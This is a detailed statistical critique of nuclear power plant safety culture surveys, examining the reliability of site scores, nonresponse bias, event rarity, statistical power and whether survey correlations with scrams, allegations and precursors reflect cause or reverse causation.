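Each site average also has a standard error of about 0.11, so two sites, or two surveys of the same site, have to differ by about 0.31 before sampling error is an unlikely explanation. INPO advises plants to watch the trend in their scores, but with samples of 46, a plant's score could fall by one standard deviation of the true differences between sites and the change would still be within sampling error. Sampling error is much smaller at a plant where most of the workforce answers the survey.

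The same calculation for each of the nine factors gives very uneven results.

| Factor | F | ICC(1) | ICC(2) | Standard deviation of true site scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 5.09 | 0.082 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Decision-making | 3.29 | 0.047 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Prioritising safety | 3.17 | 0.045 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Safety communication | 2.87 | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Questioning attitude | 2.65 | 0.035 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
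| Supervisor responsibility | 2.20 | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 2.06 | 0.023 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Training quality | 1.71 | 0.015 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Personal responsibility | 1.42 | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Management commitment is the most reliable factor, probably because everyone at a site has the same senior managers. Employees at a site have different supervisors, and the site explains much less of the variation in their opinions of those supervisors. For personal responsibility, less than 1% of the variation lies between sites, and the true site scores differ by about a twentieth of a point, so differences in plant rankings on this factor would mostly be due to chance.

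The paper states that ICC(2) exceeded 0.70, a conventional minimum, for the overall score and four of the factors "at all sites". By the formula above, only management commitment clearly exceeds it, and decision-making falls just short at 0.696. The phrase "at all sites" suggests that the authors calculated a separate value for each site, perhaps by checking whether colleagues gave high and low ratings to the same statements. That would be a different test, because answers could look consistent within every site even if all the sites were identical. For example, workers everywhere might agree more readily that they should report problems than that managers reward them for it.

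The exact cut-off matters little, since a factor at 0.68 is hardly worse than one at 0.72. But the overall score reaches 0.70 only with about 40 respondents, and its reliability is about 0.64 at a site with 30. Many organisations never check reliability. According to the Department of Energy, all the organisations it assessed relied mainly on surveys to quantify improvements in safety culture, but only three could show that their surveys were valid and reliable.

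### What unreliable averages do to a correlation

Statisticians have a formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by low reliability:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Unreliable site scores are a small part of why the correlations are modest. Outcome counts are noisy too, but treating them as perfectly reliable isolates the effect of noise in the survey. The square root of an ICC(2) of 0.73 is 0.85, so survey noise reduces the true correlation by about 15%. With perfectly reliable site scores, the 2010 correlation with scrams would have been about -0.43 instead of -0.37. If all 100 or so people invited at each site had replied, reliability would have risen to about 0.85 and the observed correlation would have strengthened to about -0.40.

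The correction also makes the nuclear results look slightly better beside those from other industries than they do in the paper. Morrow and colleagues compared their correlations with averages of 0.22 to 0.39 from three reviews, but only the reviews' averages were corrected for unreliability. Correcting for the survey's noise alone raises the average nuclear correlation from about 0.26 to 0.31 in absolute value.

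For personal responsibility, the square root of the reliability is 0.54, so a true correlation of -0.45 would appear as about -0.24, just too small to be significant with 63 sites. The factor's 22 correlations average -0.10, compared with -0.27 for management commitment. After correction, the averages are about -0.18 and -0.30, so unreliability explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. Questioning attitude had some of the strongest correlations in the study despite a reliability of only 0.62, so its true correlations are probably stronger than the measured ones.

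A correlation corrected for noise helps only in judging how strong the underlying relationship might be. An operator cannot use it to forecast, because the plant's actual score still contains the noise.

### Why nearly all the statements move together

Survey suppliers often quote a different kind of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the survey's statements. For the 2010 survey it was 0.98. Alpha doesn't measure whether the survey can distinguish plants. A value of 0.98 is also easier to reach than it sounds, because alpha rises with the number of statements. With 60 statements, an average correlation of about 0.45 between any two is enough.

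Valerie Barnes told the NRC's advisory committee that safety culture is "a fairly unitary concept" and likened the survey's large common component to general intelligence. One sensible explanation is that the same managers decide on staffing, training and priorities, so a plant with good managers should do well on all of them. But people who like their employer may also give it high marks for things they have never observed. The original 110 statements included "Staffing levels are adequate to meet work demands" and one about whether leaders treat people with dignity. Both could appear in any company's staff survey. Said Abdel-Khalik, a committee member, asked whether 3,000 emergency room nurses would answer differently if someone removed the word "nuclear". Ken Koves of INPO replied that their answers probably would differ to some degree.

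The researchers also added to the overlap when they shortened the survey. They treated a correlation below 0.40 with all the other statements as a reason to drop a statement. This is normal practice, but it removes the statements most likely to measure something separate.

Other nuclear surveys have the same pattern. Correlations between the dimensions of the British survey range from 0.33 to 0.85. Miller and colleagues surveyed American nuclear organisations for six years and report in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* (2019) that one factor, leaders' behaviour and decisions, accounted for 75% of the variance in perceptions.

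Workers may be thinking more of their line managers than of senior leaders when they answer general safety climate questions. Siegl and colleagues compared their draft with an existing safety climate questionnaire. Scores on the existing questionnaire correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with ratings of line managers, but only 0.54 to 0.58 with ratings of senior leaders. If a general climate score mostly reflects a worker's immediate boss, a site score mostly averages workers' views of dozens of different bosses.

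The nine factors come from individual answers, which vary mostly among workers at the same site, so the factors describe how workers differ from one another. Plants may differ on fewer factors, or on different ones, and 63 site averages are too few to find out.

### The ecological fallacy

In 2010 Koves told the committee that with the correlations "we have moved from an individual level analysis up to a station level analysis". Conclusions do not automatically make the same move in the other direction. The mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds for the people or teams inside the groups is called the ecological fallacy. An invented example with two teams at each of three sites shows how it happens:

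| Site | Team | Survey score | Errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.0 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 5.4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5.4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6.2 | 3 |

The site averages are 5.2, 5.6 and 6.0, with an average of 4, 3 and 2 errors per team, so the correlation between sites is -1. Yet at every site the team with the higher score makes more errors. This could happen if the more careful team knows more about the plant's defects and so rates the plant lower. A manager who relied on the correlation between sites and sent the lower-scoring team for retraining would pick the team that makes fewer errors each time.

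In the actual survey, the overall score correlated most strongly with the 2011 chemistry index, but only 3% of respondents worked in chemistry, or one or two people at a typical site. The correlation is between the whole workforce's opinions and the work of a few of its members, and may exist because well-run plants do well at both. It gives almost no evidence about whether chemistry staff with a low opinion of their plant keep its water less pure.

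Results about teams do not automatically apply to plants either. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Dov Zohar found that the safety climate of work groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. They point out that it is hard to generalise from such groups to an organisation's culture.

### Weak departments, contractors and managers

A plant can have several cultures. Bethune, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations*, argue that safety culture surveys really measure the climate of the local workplace. In their first round of surveys in English health and social care, the share of staff with a positive view of safety was 26% in a medical assessment unit, 36% in an emergency department, 47% in a maternity department and 85% in a social care organisation. These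 units do very different work, as do the control room and maintenance workshop of a nuclear plant, so staff views of safety may also differ within a plant.

A site average can hide a weak department. If the chemistry staff at an average site scored 4.0, far below the site's 5.6, they would lower the site score by only about 0.05, because they make up 3% of the sample. That is less than half the score's standard error. Operations staff, who run the reactor, are 16% of respondents. If they scored a full point below everyone else, the site score would fall by 0.16, nearly one standard deviation of the true differences between sites. Someone who saw only the site score couldn't tell this from a slight, harmless dip across the whole workforce.

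Breaking the results down by department is the obvious way to find a weak one, but a sample of 46 includes only about seven people from operations and two from systems engineering. When the NRC does its own assessment of a plant's culture, its procedure calls for information from each functional group, and for two different assessors to lead focus groups of randomly chosen staff from the same area. This takes much longer than a questionnaire but makes a weak department harder to miss.

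Contractors made up 7% of respondents in 2010, but the vendor's lists covered only long-term contractors, not the temporary workers plants hire for refuelling outages. The count of allegations covers all personnel at a site, including contractors. A plant whose temporary workers distrusted it could therefore have a good survey score and many allegations, which would weaken the correlation between the two.

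A plant's score also depends on how many of the respondents are managers. Miller and colleagues found that managers almost always rate safety culture more highly than the people they manage, though the size of the gap varies. If managers at a plant score 0.8 higher than workers, a sample with 30% managers will average 0.12 more than one with 15%, which is well over half a standard deviation of the true differences between sites. Random invitations keep the mix about right on average, provided that managers and workers are equally likely to reply. The paper mentions questions on work group and contract status but none on rank, so its analysis could not have adjusted for rank. The gap might be a better warning than the average score, since a large gap suggests that managers do not know what their staff see, but nobody has tested this against plant performance with the 2010 data.

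### People who did not reply

Slightly more than half of those invited in 2010 did not respond. The resulting error in a site score is simple to write down:

error = share who did not reply × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

When 52% of responses are missing, and respondents would score 0.4 points higher than nonrespondents, the site score is 0.21 points too high. That error is slightly larger than the standard deviation of true scores across sites. The ranking of sites is reliable only if the error is about the same at every site, and the survey data alone can't show whether it is.

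Koves defended the minimum of 30 replies per site by citing the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of random samples. Only the invitations were random, however, and more replies of the same kind would make a biased average more precise without reducing the bias. The reminders may have added a small difference between sites. The vendor stopped sending them once a site had 30 replies, so plants with reluctant staff received more prompting.

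The survey's length probably reduced the number of replies too. Of the 813 AREVA employees who started their company's version, about 140 did not finish it, and Koves said that many gave up after about the first page. People who abandon a long questionnaire about their employer may well think differently from those who complete it.

It would have helped to check whether the half who did not reply held different views. Researchers can telephone a few dozen non-respondents and ask them about five or six of the statements, or compare early replies with those that came only after a reminder. The paper reports neither check. It does say that the mix of work groups among those who replied was broadly representative, which is some reassurance, but non-respondents may still have thought differently from colleagues in the same group.

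### Choosing the level

The 2010 study scored each site as a whole, which was practical because plants and regulators collect their performance data by reactor or by site. Many sites have two or three reactors, which usually share managers and much of their staff. Scoring each reactor separately would add cases, but most of them would repeat the same opinions.

Scoring each department separately would link the answers more closely to the work that causes events. For instance, a company could compare its maintenance department's score with maintenance errors. But each department has few respondents and very few events, and someone has to decide which department caused each event.

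Siegl and colleagues analysed their British results by company. They had 3,480 respondents, or about 230 per company, so the company averages should be much more precise than those of the American sites. But only 15 companies took part. The American survey has a milder version of this problem. If an operator's head office sets the culture at all its plants, the 63 sites contain fewer than 63 independent cultures.

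Analysts can study several levels at once with a multilevel model. It can estimate how much of the variation in answers lies between companies, between sites in a company and between departments at a site, and then relate each part to events separately. The model works only if the survey records each respondent's department and rank, and enough people answer in every department. In 2010 there were about 46 replies per site, which was too few for this.

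## Too few events to test against

A larger survey would give more precise site scores, but it wouldn't add events to compare them with, and the most important events very rarely happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports to Congress each year on "abnormal occurrences", the events it considers significant for public health or safety. It found none at commercial nuclear plants in fiscal year 2024 or 2025. When every plant has zero events, no correlation with survey scores can be calculated.

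### How many events a test needs

Suppose an analyst ranks the plants by survey score, splits them at the middle and counts the serious events in each half. If the score is useless, an event is as likely to happen in one half as in the other, so the lower-scoring half should have about 1/2 of them. If the lower-scoring plants have twice the event rate, they should have about 2/3. The number of events needed to tell 2/3 from 1/2, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

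N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

About 70 serious accidents would be enough to test whether the surveys predict them. If one happens every 1,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one every ten years, and the analyst would need about 700 years of data. Even this rate is probably too high, since Three Mile Island is still the only accident of its kind at a large American plant.

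Scrams are common enough to supply 70 events in about two years. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running count that the nuclear jobs website NukeWorker compiles from NRC reports, lists 779 since January 2011. The yearly total peaked at 69 in 2013 and has averaged 41 over the last five full years.

"Precursors" fall between scrams and accidents. They are events or equipment faults that, by the NRC's calculation, raised the chance of damage to the reactor core by at least about one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 from 2015 to 2024. Two were "important" precursors, which raised the chance by at least one in 10,000.

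| Event | US rate | Time to collect 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 0.1 a year (assumed) | 700 years |
| Important precursor | 0.2 a year | 350 years |
| Any precursor | 7.4 a year | 9.5 years |
| Scram | 41 a year | 20 months |

Scrams are becoming rarer, which makes a survey harder to test. NukeWorker had listed only 19 scrams for 2026 by mid-November, and at that rate plants would take more than three years to have 70.

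Analysts also have to avoid mixing two scram counts. For the NRC's public list of scrams, staff read each event report and judge such things as whether the reactor was critical and whether the shutdown was planned. The list overlaps with the performance indicator that plants report every quarter, but some events appear in only one, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*.

The 2010 survey's result for scrams also amounts to roughly a doubling of the event rate. Its correlation of -0.37 implies that the lower-scoring half of sites averaged about 1.4 scrams and the higher-scoring half about 0.7, if site scores were roughly normally distributed and the relationship was linear. A modest-sounding correlation can correspond to a difference this large because luck accounts for so much of the remaining variation.

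### Luck in the scram counts

A plant can easily have no scrams in a year when an equally well-run plant has two. The Poisson distribution describes counts like these, where events happen independently at a steady rate. Its variance equals its mean, so we can calculate how much the counts should vary by chance from their average alone.

Morrow and colleagues report that sites averaged 1.05 scrams in 2010, with a standard deviation of 1.27 (a variance of 1.61). Luck alone would produce a variance of 1.05, or 65% of the total. The remaining 0.56 reflects real differences between sites, whose underlying scram rates had a standard deviation of about 0.75.

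This calculation assumes that each site's figure is the total for all its reactors, which the paper does not specify. The country had 104 reactors at 65 sites, so an average of 1.05 per reactor would mean well over 100 scrams in 2010. NukeWorker's totals have never reached 70, so the figures are more likely to be site totals. If they are averages across each site's reactors, luck would still make up 40 to 50% of the variance. The figures are also rates per 7,000 hours of operation, and most reactors run longer than that in a year, which lowers luck's share from 65% to a little under 60%.

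If 65% of the variance is luck, one year's scrams have a reliability of 0.35. Even a perfect measure of each site's underlying scram rate would correlate at only √0.35, or 0.59, with that year's scrams. The survey's reliability of 0.73 lowers that maximum to about 0.50. The observed correlation of -0.37 is large by comparison. Still, the true correlation is too uncertain to report as -0.74 (-0.37 divided by 0.50), because the same division turns the 95% interval into a range from about -0.26 to beyond -1, the lowest possible correlation.

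Counting scrams over more years reduces the effect of luck. Over five years, the Poisson variance of a site's annual average falls from 1.05 to 0.21, and the highest correlation a perfect measure could be expected to reach rises from 0.59 to 0.85. This works only if the plants' underlying rates hold steady. NukeWorker's count since 2011 offers some evidence that differences between plants persist. One reactor has had 29 scrams, while the average across 103 reactors is about 8, and luck alone would seldom give any of them more than 17. But a plant can replace its managers and much of its equipment in five years, so an analyst may end up comparing its later scrams with survey answers from people who have left.

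### Why more sites are not available

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when the relationship is real. With 63 sites and a true correlation of 0.25, it is about 50%. The number of sites needed for a power of 80% comes from the same Fisher transformation as the confidence intervals, which turns 0.25 into 0.255:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.255)² + 3 ≈ 123

The United States had 65 sites in 2010, so the researchers could not have solved the problem by recruiting more of them. Samples in other industries can be even smaller. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Mearns and others of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, in which the correlations between safety climate and accident rates had the expected sign but were not significant. With 13 installations, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.25,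 a study of that size would find a significant result about one time in eight. A test on the handful of leading AI companies would have even less power.

Low power also exaggerates the significant results. If the true correlation is 0.25 and only values above 0.25 are significant, the significant ones will average about 0.35. The thirteen significant correlations between the overall survey score and plant performance average 0.33, and a plant manager who read only those would overestimate how closely the two are related.

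Researchers cannot solve this problem by adding sites, but more years of outcomes would help. If the correlation with one year's scrams is really 0.25, using five years of scrams would raise it to about 0.36, because luck would account for less of the difference between sites. The power with 63 sites would then be about 83%, again assuming the plants' underlying rates did not change. INPO and the NRC already have the scram records and the 2010 scores, so this would take them little work.

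### Could one or two plants produce the result?

When Ken Koves of INPO showed the correlations to the NRC's advisory committee in November 2010, its chairman, Dennis Bley, objected that almost all plants have no scrams in a given year. According to the transcript published by the NRC, Bley said the correlation with scrams might mean only that one plant had one scram and that its staff had scored it a little lower. Koves answered that a longer period would contain more scrams, but could not say how long a period the figures covered. Bley replied that nearly all plants would still have none unless the analysts went back more than ten years. He said the correlation was clearly there, but "it could be a single data point", and no more than one or two.

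Koves conceded that scrams might have "a very restricted range", meaning that the plants differed very little on this measure. He pointed out that the NRC's action matrix also has a restricted range, yet the survey correlated with it.

A restricted range usually weakens a correlation, so finding one anyway is mildly encouraging. But Koves's reply does not answer Bley's objection. When most plants are tied, the correlation depends almost entirely on the few that differ, and this applies to the action matrix as much as to scrams. In 2010 the average column was 1.29, so the 63 sites together were only about 18 steps above column 1. The range is even narrower now. According to the nuclear news agency NucNet, the five reactors outside column 1 for 2025 were at Hope Creek, Summer, South Texas and Watts Bar, so any correlation with that year's action matrix would depend on four sites. Even if those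 sites had the four lowest survey scores in the country, the correlation would be only about -0.5.

The figures published in 2014 show that Bley was too pessimistic about scrams. Sites averaged 1.05 scrams in 2010, and given the reported spread, probably about 40% of them had none, rather than nearly all. The highest rate at any site was 5.10. If that site's survey score was two standard deviations below average, removing the site would weaken the correlation from -0.37 to about -0.30. If the score was three standard deviations below, the correlation would weaken to about -0.25. One site is therefore very unlikely to account for the whole correlation, though two or three could account for a good part of it.

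Bley's worry fits some of the other measures much better. The table shows how much of the variance comes from the highest site, calculated from the averages, standard deviations and maximums that Morrow and colleagues report. In a bell-shaped distribution with 63 sites, the highest site would account for about 9% of the variance.

| Outcome | 2010 average | 2010 standard deviation | Highest site in 2010 | Its share of the 2010 variance | Highest site's share in 2011 |
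|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | 1.05 | 1.27 | 5.10 | 16% | Unknown (misprint) |
| Allegations | 6.03 | 8.48 | 66 | 81% | 18% |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | 11.62 | 8.14 | 49 | 34% | 31% |
| Findings in human performance | 7.77 | 5.38 | 36 | 44% | 18% |
| Findings in problem identification and resolution | 3.85 | 4.29 | 23 | 32% | 37% |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | 0.25 | 0.82 | 5 | 54% | 27% |

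One site had 66 allegations in 2010. The other 62 sites averaged 5.1 with a standard deviation of 3.6, which is close to the spread across all sites in 2011. The published correlation between the overall survey score and allegations in 2010 was -0.21. How to interpret it depends almost entirely on the survey score of the site with 66 allegations. If that score was average, the correlation among the other 62 sites was about -0.49, which is strong for this field. If it was slightly less than two standard deviations below average, the correlation among the others was zero. Nobody outside the project can tell which case is closer to the truth.

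The 2011 figures are a better guide to allegations because no site had more than 16 that year. Allegations still correlated with both the overall score and questioning attitude, and more strongly than in 2010, so the relationship between the survey and allegations does not depend on the extreme site.

The paper uses ordinary (Pearson) correlations throughout, which give extreme values a lot of weight. A rank correlation would have treated the site with 66 allegations only as the highest of 63. Methods designed for counts, such as negative binomial regression, would have suited the data even better. The simplest answer to Bley would have been a scatterplot without plant names, which would have protected the plants' identities nearly as well as a table of correlations does.

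### Do scrams and accidents have the same causes?

Even a strong correlation with scrams would matter little if scrams were unrelated to accidents. Core damage generally requires both an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and the failure of the systems meant to cope with it. Scrams are mostly evidence about initiating events, so a plant could go years without a scram while its backup generators were out of order.

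The argument for using scrams anyway is that the same departments, with the same habits, handle both the power-generating equipment and the safety equipment. If technicians skip steps when they service a feedwater pump, they may also skip them on a backup generator. NEI, the industry's trade association, argues that operating performance and safety are connected, and cites improvements in both over two decades. But both could have improved for separate reasons. A better test would be whether the plants with the fewest scrams also have the most reliable safety equipment.

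Some scrams also reflect good judgement. Operators started 315 of the 779 scrams in NukeWorker's count by hand, and a plant with a good safety culture would want its operators to shut the reactor down at the first sign of trouble. A better culture could therefore increase manual scrams while reducing automatic ones, which would pull the correlation towards zero.

Counting only scrams in which something else also went wrong would be an obvious improvement, but it has drawbacks. The NRC has an indicator for these, "unplanned scrams with complications", which replaced an earlier one that had raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for NEI, proposes abolishing the current indicator. Riti points out that the NRC could not tie it to changes in the frequency of core damage, so its threshold only picks out plants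 that differ from the industry norm. Plant designs also affect what counts as a complication. Four of the eight formal questions about indicator rules since 2022 were about this indicator. NEI has an interest in fewer indicators, but these problems are real for researchers too.

Minor inspection findings more plausibly share causes with serious ones. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee mistakenly closed a valve on one of the two trains of the residual heat removal system, which cools the core after a shutdown. The other train was already out of service for maintenance. Neither train was available until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and inspectors issued a Green finding, the lowest grade, as Hunter reports. The same mistake would have been far more serious if nobody had noticed it for several days. When an event's severity depends on how soon someone happens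 to notice it, minor events provide evidence about major ones. But many Green findings concern problems that could never have threatened the core.

Injuries such as falls have little to do with the reactor, but the 2010 survey also failed to correlate with injury rates for a statistical reason. Plants report injuries per 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 full-time staff. At a site with 1,000 staff, the average rate of 0.10 means one injury a year, and luck alone would give such rates a standard deviation of 0.10. The actual standard deviation was 0.08, so the plants' injury rates differed no more than if every plant had been equally dangerous, and no survey could have predicted differences that small. Sites would need about 1,600 staff for luck alone to produce a standard deviation as low as 0.08. The correlation of zero in 2010 is therefore very poor evidence that safety culture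 has no effect on injuries.

Correlations also can't be chained together to show that survey scores predict accidents. Site scores correlate at -0.37 with scrams. Suppose that scrams correlate at 0.50 with a plant's true risk of an accident, though nobody knows the real figure. The correlation between site scores and accident risk could then be anything from -0.99 to 0.62. If the scores were related to accident risk only through scrams, the correlation would be the product of those two figures, about -0.19, and the scores would account for less than 4% of the variance in accident risk.

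### Precursors instead of accidents

Precursors are the closest available substitute for accidents. When an initiating event occurs, the NRC uses a computer model of the plant to estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given everything that had failed. When equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, the agency estimates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the agency has set its threshold for initiating events since 1988 to exclude scrams in which no safety equipment failed, because their risk is usually low. Most of the events in the survey's best-known correlation would therefore not count as precursors.

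Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant's safety systems when it loses power from the grid. At North Anna 2 in Virginia, one was degraded for 93 days. Only two of the ten began with an event at an operating reactor, so a study of scrams alone would have missed the other eight.

Precursors are a useful outcome to test surveys against because the NRC grades them by risk and culture surveys ask about some of their causes. Hunter found that inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting problems were the most likely causes of the inspection findings that contributed most to risk. The NRC can also record a precursor when nobody is at fault. After a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the agency found no performance deficiency but still recorded a precursor for each of the two reactors. It publishes precursors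 by plant in an online database, so outsiders could run the test if they had the survey scores.

Precursors are only partly independent of inspectors. Inspection findings accounted for 51% of the precursors from 2015 to 2024, and eight of the ten in 2024. If inspectors look harder at a plant with a poor reputation, they may find more precursors there, and staff who know the reputation may give the plant lower survey scores.

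The number of precursors also depends on how they are counted. The generator failure at Sequoyah counted twice because it affected two reactors. The threshold for counting an initiating event also differs between plants. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down. The NRC put the chance of core damage at six in a million, which was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event was not a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas 1 in July was counted as a precursor, although the chance of core damage was lower, at four in a million.

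Weighting each precursor by its risk would deal with this, but it would bring back the problem of the site with 66 allegations. The two important precursors account for about 65% of the risk from all 74, so the result would depend on the survey scores of at most two sites. Both of these precursors began with the loss of grid power, which plants cannot always prevent. Natural events such as hurricanes and high winds caused five of the 74 precursors.

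The main difficulty is still that precursors are rare. The 63 sites have 7.4 a year between them, or about 0.12 per site. If underlying precursor rates vary between sites as much, relative to the average, as scram rates did, a perfect measure of those rates would correlate at only about 0.24 with a single year's precursors. That is too weak to be statistically significant with 63 sites.

Using ten years of precursors would raise this ceiling to about 0.61, roughly the same as for one year of scrams. But plants can change a lot in ten years. South Texas had only one precursor on record, from 1993, before it had three in 2024. An analyst using the record up to 2023 would have classed it among the country's safest sites.

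## Whether culture drives performance or performance drives the answers

Plants whose staff gave low survey scores in 2010 tended to have more scrams, which could have three explanations. Staff at a plant with a weak culture may take more shortcuts, which cause scrams. Scrams and poor ratings from the regulator may make staff answer more negatively. A shortage of money, bad managers or ageing equipment may cause both scrams and negative answers. A plant's bad reputation may also influence both its staff and the NRC's inspectors, so that low scores go with more inspection findings even if the plant is no worse than others.

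More than one of these explanations may be true, and each has a different remedy. If a weak culture causes scrams, better supervision and training should reduce them. If old pumps cause both the scrams and the poor survey answers, the owner should replace the pumps.

### Workers know how their plant is doing

People who work at a plant can hardly miss a scram. The reactor stops, managers meet to discuss the cause, and the NRC lists the event publicly. The NRC also updates every plant's column in the action matrix each quarter.

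People who know a result tend to describe what led to it differently. In 1975 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment in which small groups estimated a company's future sales and earnings. He told some groups they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their actual results. The groups told they had done well described themselves as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating. Safety culture surveys cover very similar qualities.

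Old events can affect the answers too. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, point out that bad events weigh more heavily in people's judgements than good ones, and that new employees hear about accidents that happened before they joined. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, cite a 1986 study in which workers who had experienced an accident rated management's concern for safety lower than colleagues who had not. The accident may have changed their opinion, but workers with careless managers may also have more accidents.

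If nuclear staff were mainly reacting to recent events, their answers should have correlated more strongly with performance in 2010, which they partly knew, than in 2011, which they could not know. This was true for scrams (-0.37 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011). But the average correlations across all eleven measures were nearly equal, so recent events probably don't explain much of the result. A plant's longer record might explain more, since a plant that had scrammed often for ten years could have had low survey scores in 2010 and extra scrams in both years.

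INPO could use the 2010 data to measure directly how much a scram lowers the answers. The survey was open for 59 days, and at the average rate about ten of the 63 sites would have had a scram in that time. INPO could compare the answers people at those sites gave before and after the scram, and use the other sites to check whether people who reply late give lower scores even without one. With about 230 answers from before the scrams and 230 from after, a fall of 0.2 points, roughly the standard deviation of the true site scores, would probably be detectable. Scrams that began with a lightning strike or a grid fault would be especially useful, because the plant's culture did not cause them.

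### Money, managers and old equipment

A plant that puts off replacing its valves to save money will probably have more scrams. Its mechanics, who spend their shifts patching the old valves, may also disagree when surveyed that safety comes before production. Spending is then a common cause of both the survey score and the scrams. Morrow and colleagues did not adjust their correlations for a plant's age, budget or owner.

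A common cause would have to be strong to produce the whole correlation between survey scores and scrams. If it were the only connection, that correlation would equal the cause's correlation with scores multiplied by its correlation with scrams. One year's scrams depend so much on luck that nothing is likely to correlate with them above about 0.59, so to produce -0.37, the cause would have to correlate at 0.63 or more with the site scores. A plant's age is unlikely to correlate that strongly, but the quality of its managers might. If the true correlation between scores and scrams is closer to -0.25, a correlation of 0.42 with the scores would be enough.

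General working conditions seem to affect what people say about safety. Larsson Tholén, Pousette and Törner (2013), in *Causal relations between psychosocial conditions, safety climate and safety behaviour*, followed 289 people building a road tunnel under a Swedish city. Clear roles, feedback and help from colleagues improved their perceptions of safety, but did not by themselves change how safely they reported working. Wallace, Popp and Mondore (2006), in *Safety climate as a mediator between foundation climates and occupational accidents*, studied relations between managers and employees and how supported staff felt. Groups that did well on these had fewer accidents, apparently because they also had a better safety climate. These results suggest that answers to a safety survey partly reflect how people feel about their employer, but also reflect something specific to safety.

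Managers are arguably part of the culture, so they are hard to treat as a separate cause. In *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the NRC, Branch and Olson (2011) conclude that safety culture is inseparable from an organisation's wider culture. Distinguishing managers from culture still matters in practice, because replacing a bad manager might improve both the survey answers and the equipment, while a campaign about safety values might improve only the answers.

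### Inspectors who share the staff's opinion

A plant's column in the action matrix determines how many supplemental inspections it gets, and more inspection can itself produce more findings. Suppose inspectors find one deficiency for every 200 hours they spend at a plant. They will have ten findings at a plant they inspect for 2,000 hours, and fifteen at an equally good plant they inspect for 3,000 hours because of a bad result the year before. The same bad result may also have led the second plant's staff to give it a lower score on the culture survey.

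Cross-cutting aspects leave even more room for opinion. An inspector who has heard that morale is low may be quicker to blame poor decision-making. Researchers call an outcome contaminated when it partly reflects something other than the performance it should measure.

The survey correlated about as well with measures that don't depend on inspectors as with those that do, which would be unlikely if shared reputation were the main explanation. Over the two years, the overall score's average correlation was -0.27 with the five measures that depend on inspectors (all findings with a cross-cutting aspect, the two subtotals, substantive cross-cutting issues and the action matrix). It was -0.26 with scrams, the chemistry index, forced losses, human errors and injuries, none of which NRC inspectors decide. Inspectors' opinions may still have affected individual results, but they can't account for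 the general association.

Allegations pose a different problem because they come from the same workforce that answers the survey. A worker who thinks managers ignore problems may both give a low rating and complain to the NRC. The correlation of -0.48 between questioning attitude and allegations in 2011, the strongest in the study, could therefore be largely the same opinion recorded twice. A survey that detects this opinion would still be useful, but the correlation would be weaker evidence that plants with low scores are less safe.

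### Studies that separate before from after

Outside nuclear power, researchers have often compared safety climate with accidents that happened before the survey, and presented the result as evidence that climate predicts accidents. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) argue in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that these "retrospective" studies test whether injuries predict climate. In their meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, they separated retrospective studies from those that measured climate first. They also excluded any study in which the survey and the injuries might have overlapped in time, a rule that would have excluded the nuclear correlations for 2010.

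The table compares their results with two other meta-analyses, Clarke (2006) and Christian and colleagues (2009). The correlations include a correction for unreliable surveys.

| Meta-analysis | Earlier accidents and later climate | Earlier climate and later accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, individuals and groups mixed | -0.22 | -0.33 |
| Beus and colleagues, groups | -0.29 | -0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues, individuals | -0.16 | Only one study |
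| Christian and colleagues, groups | -0.39 for both kinds of study together | -0.39 for both kinds of study together |

Clarke's results point in the opposite direction from Beus and colleagues' results for groups. (Beus and colleagues give Clarke's second figure as -0.33, while Morrow and colleagues give 0.35, without the sign.) Mixing individuals with groups may explain some of the disagreement, because the correlation with earlier injuries was weaker for individuals. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate slightly better than climate predicts injuries, but they have only 10 results for one direction and 11 for the other. The uncorrected 95% intervals run from -0.41 to -0.10 and from -0.37 to -0.07, so the difference could easily be chance.

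Even a precise comparison of a survey's correlations with past and later accidents would not settle whether safety climate affects accident rates or the reverse. If both change slowly, this year's survey will correlate about equally with last year's accidents and next year's, whatever the cause.

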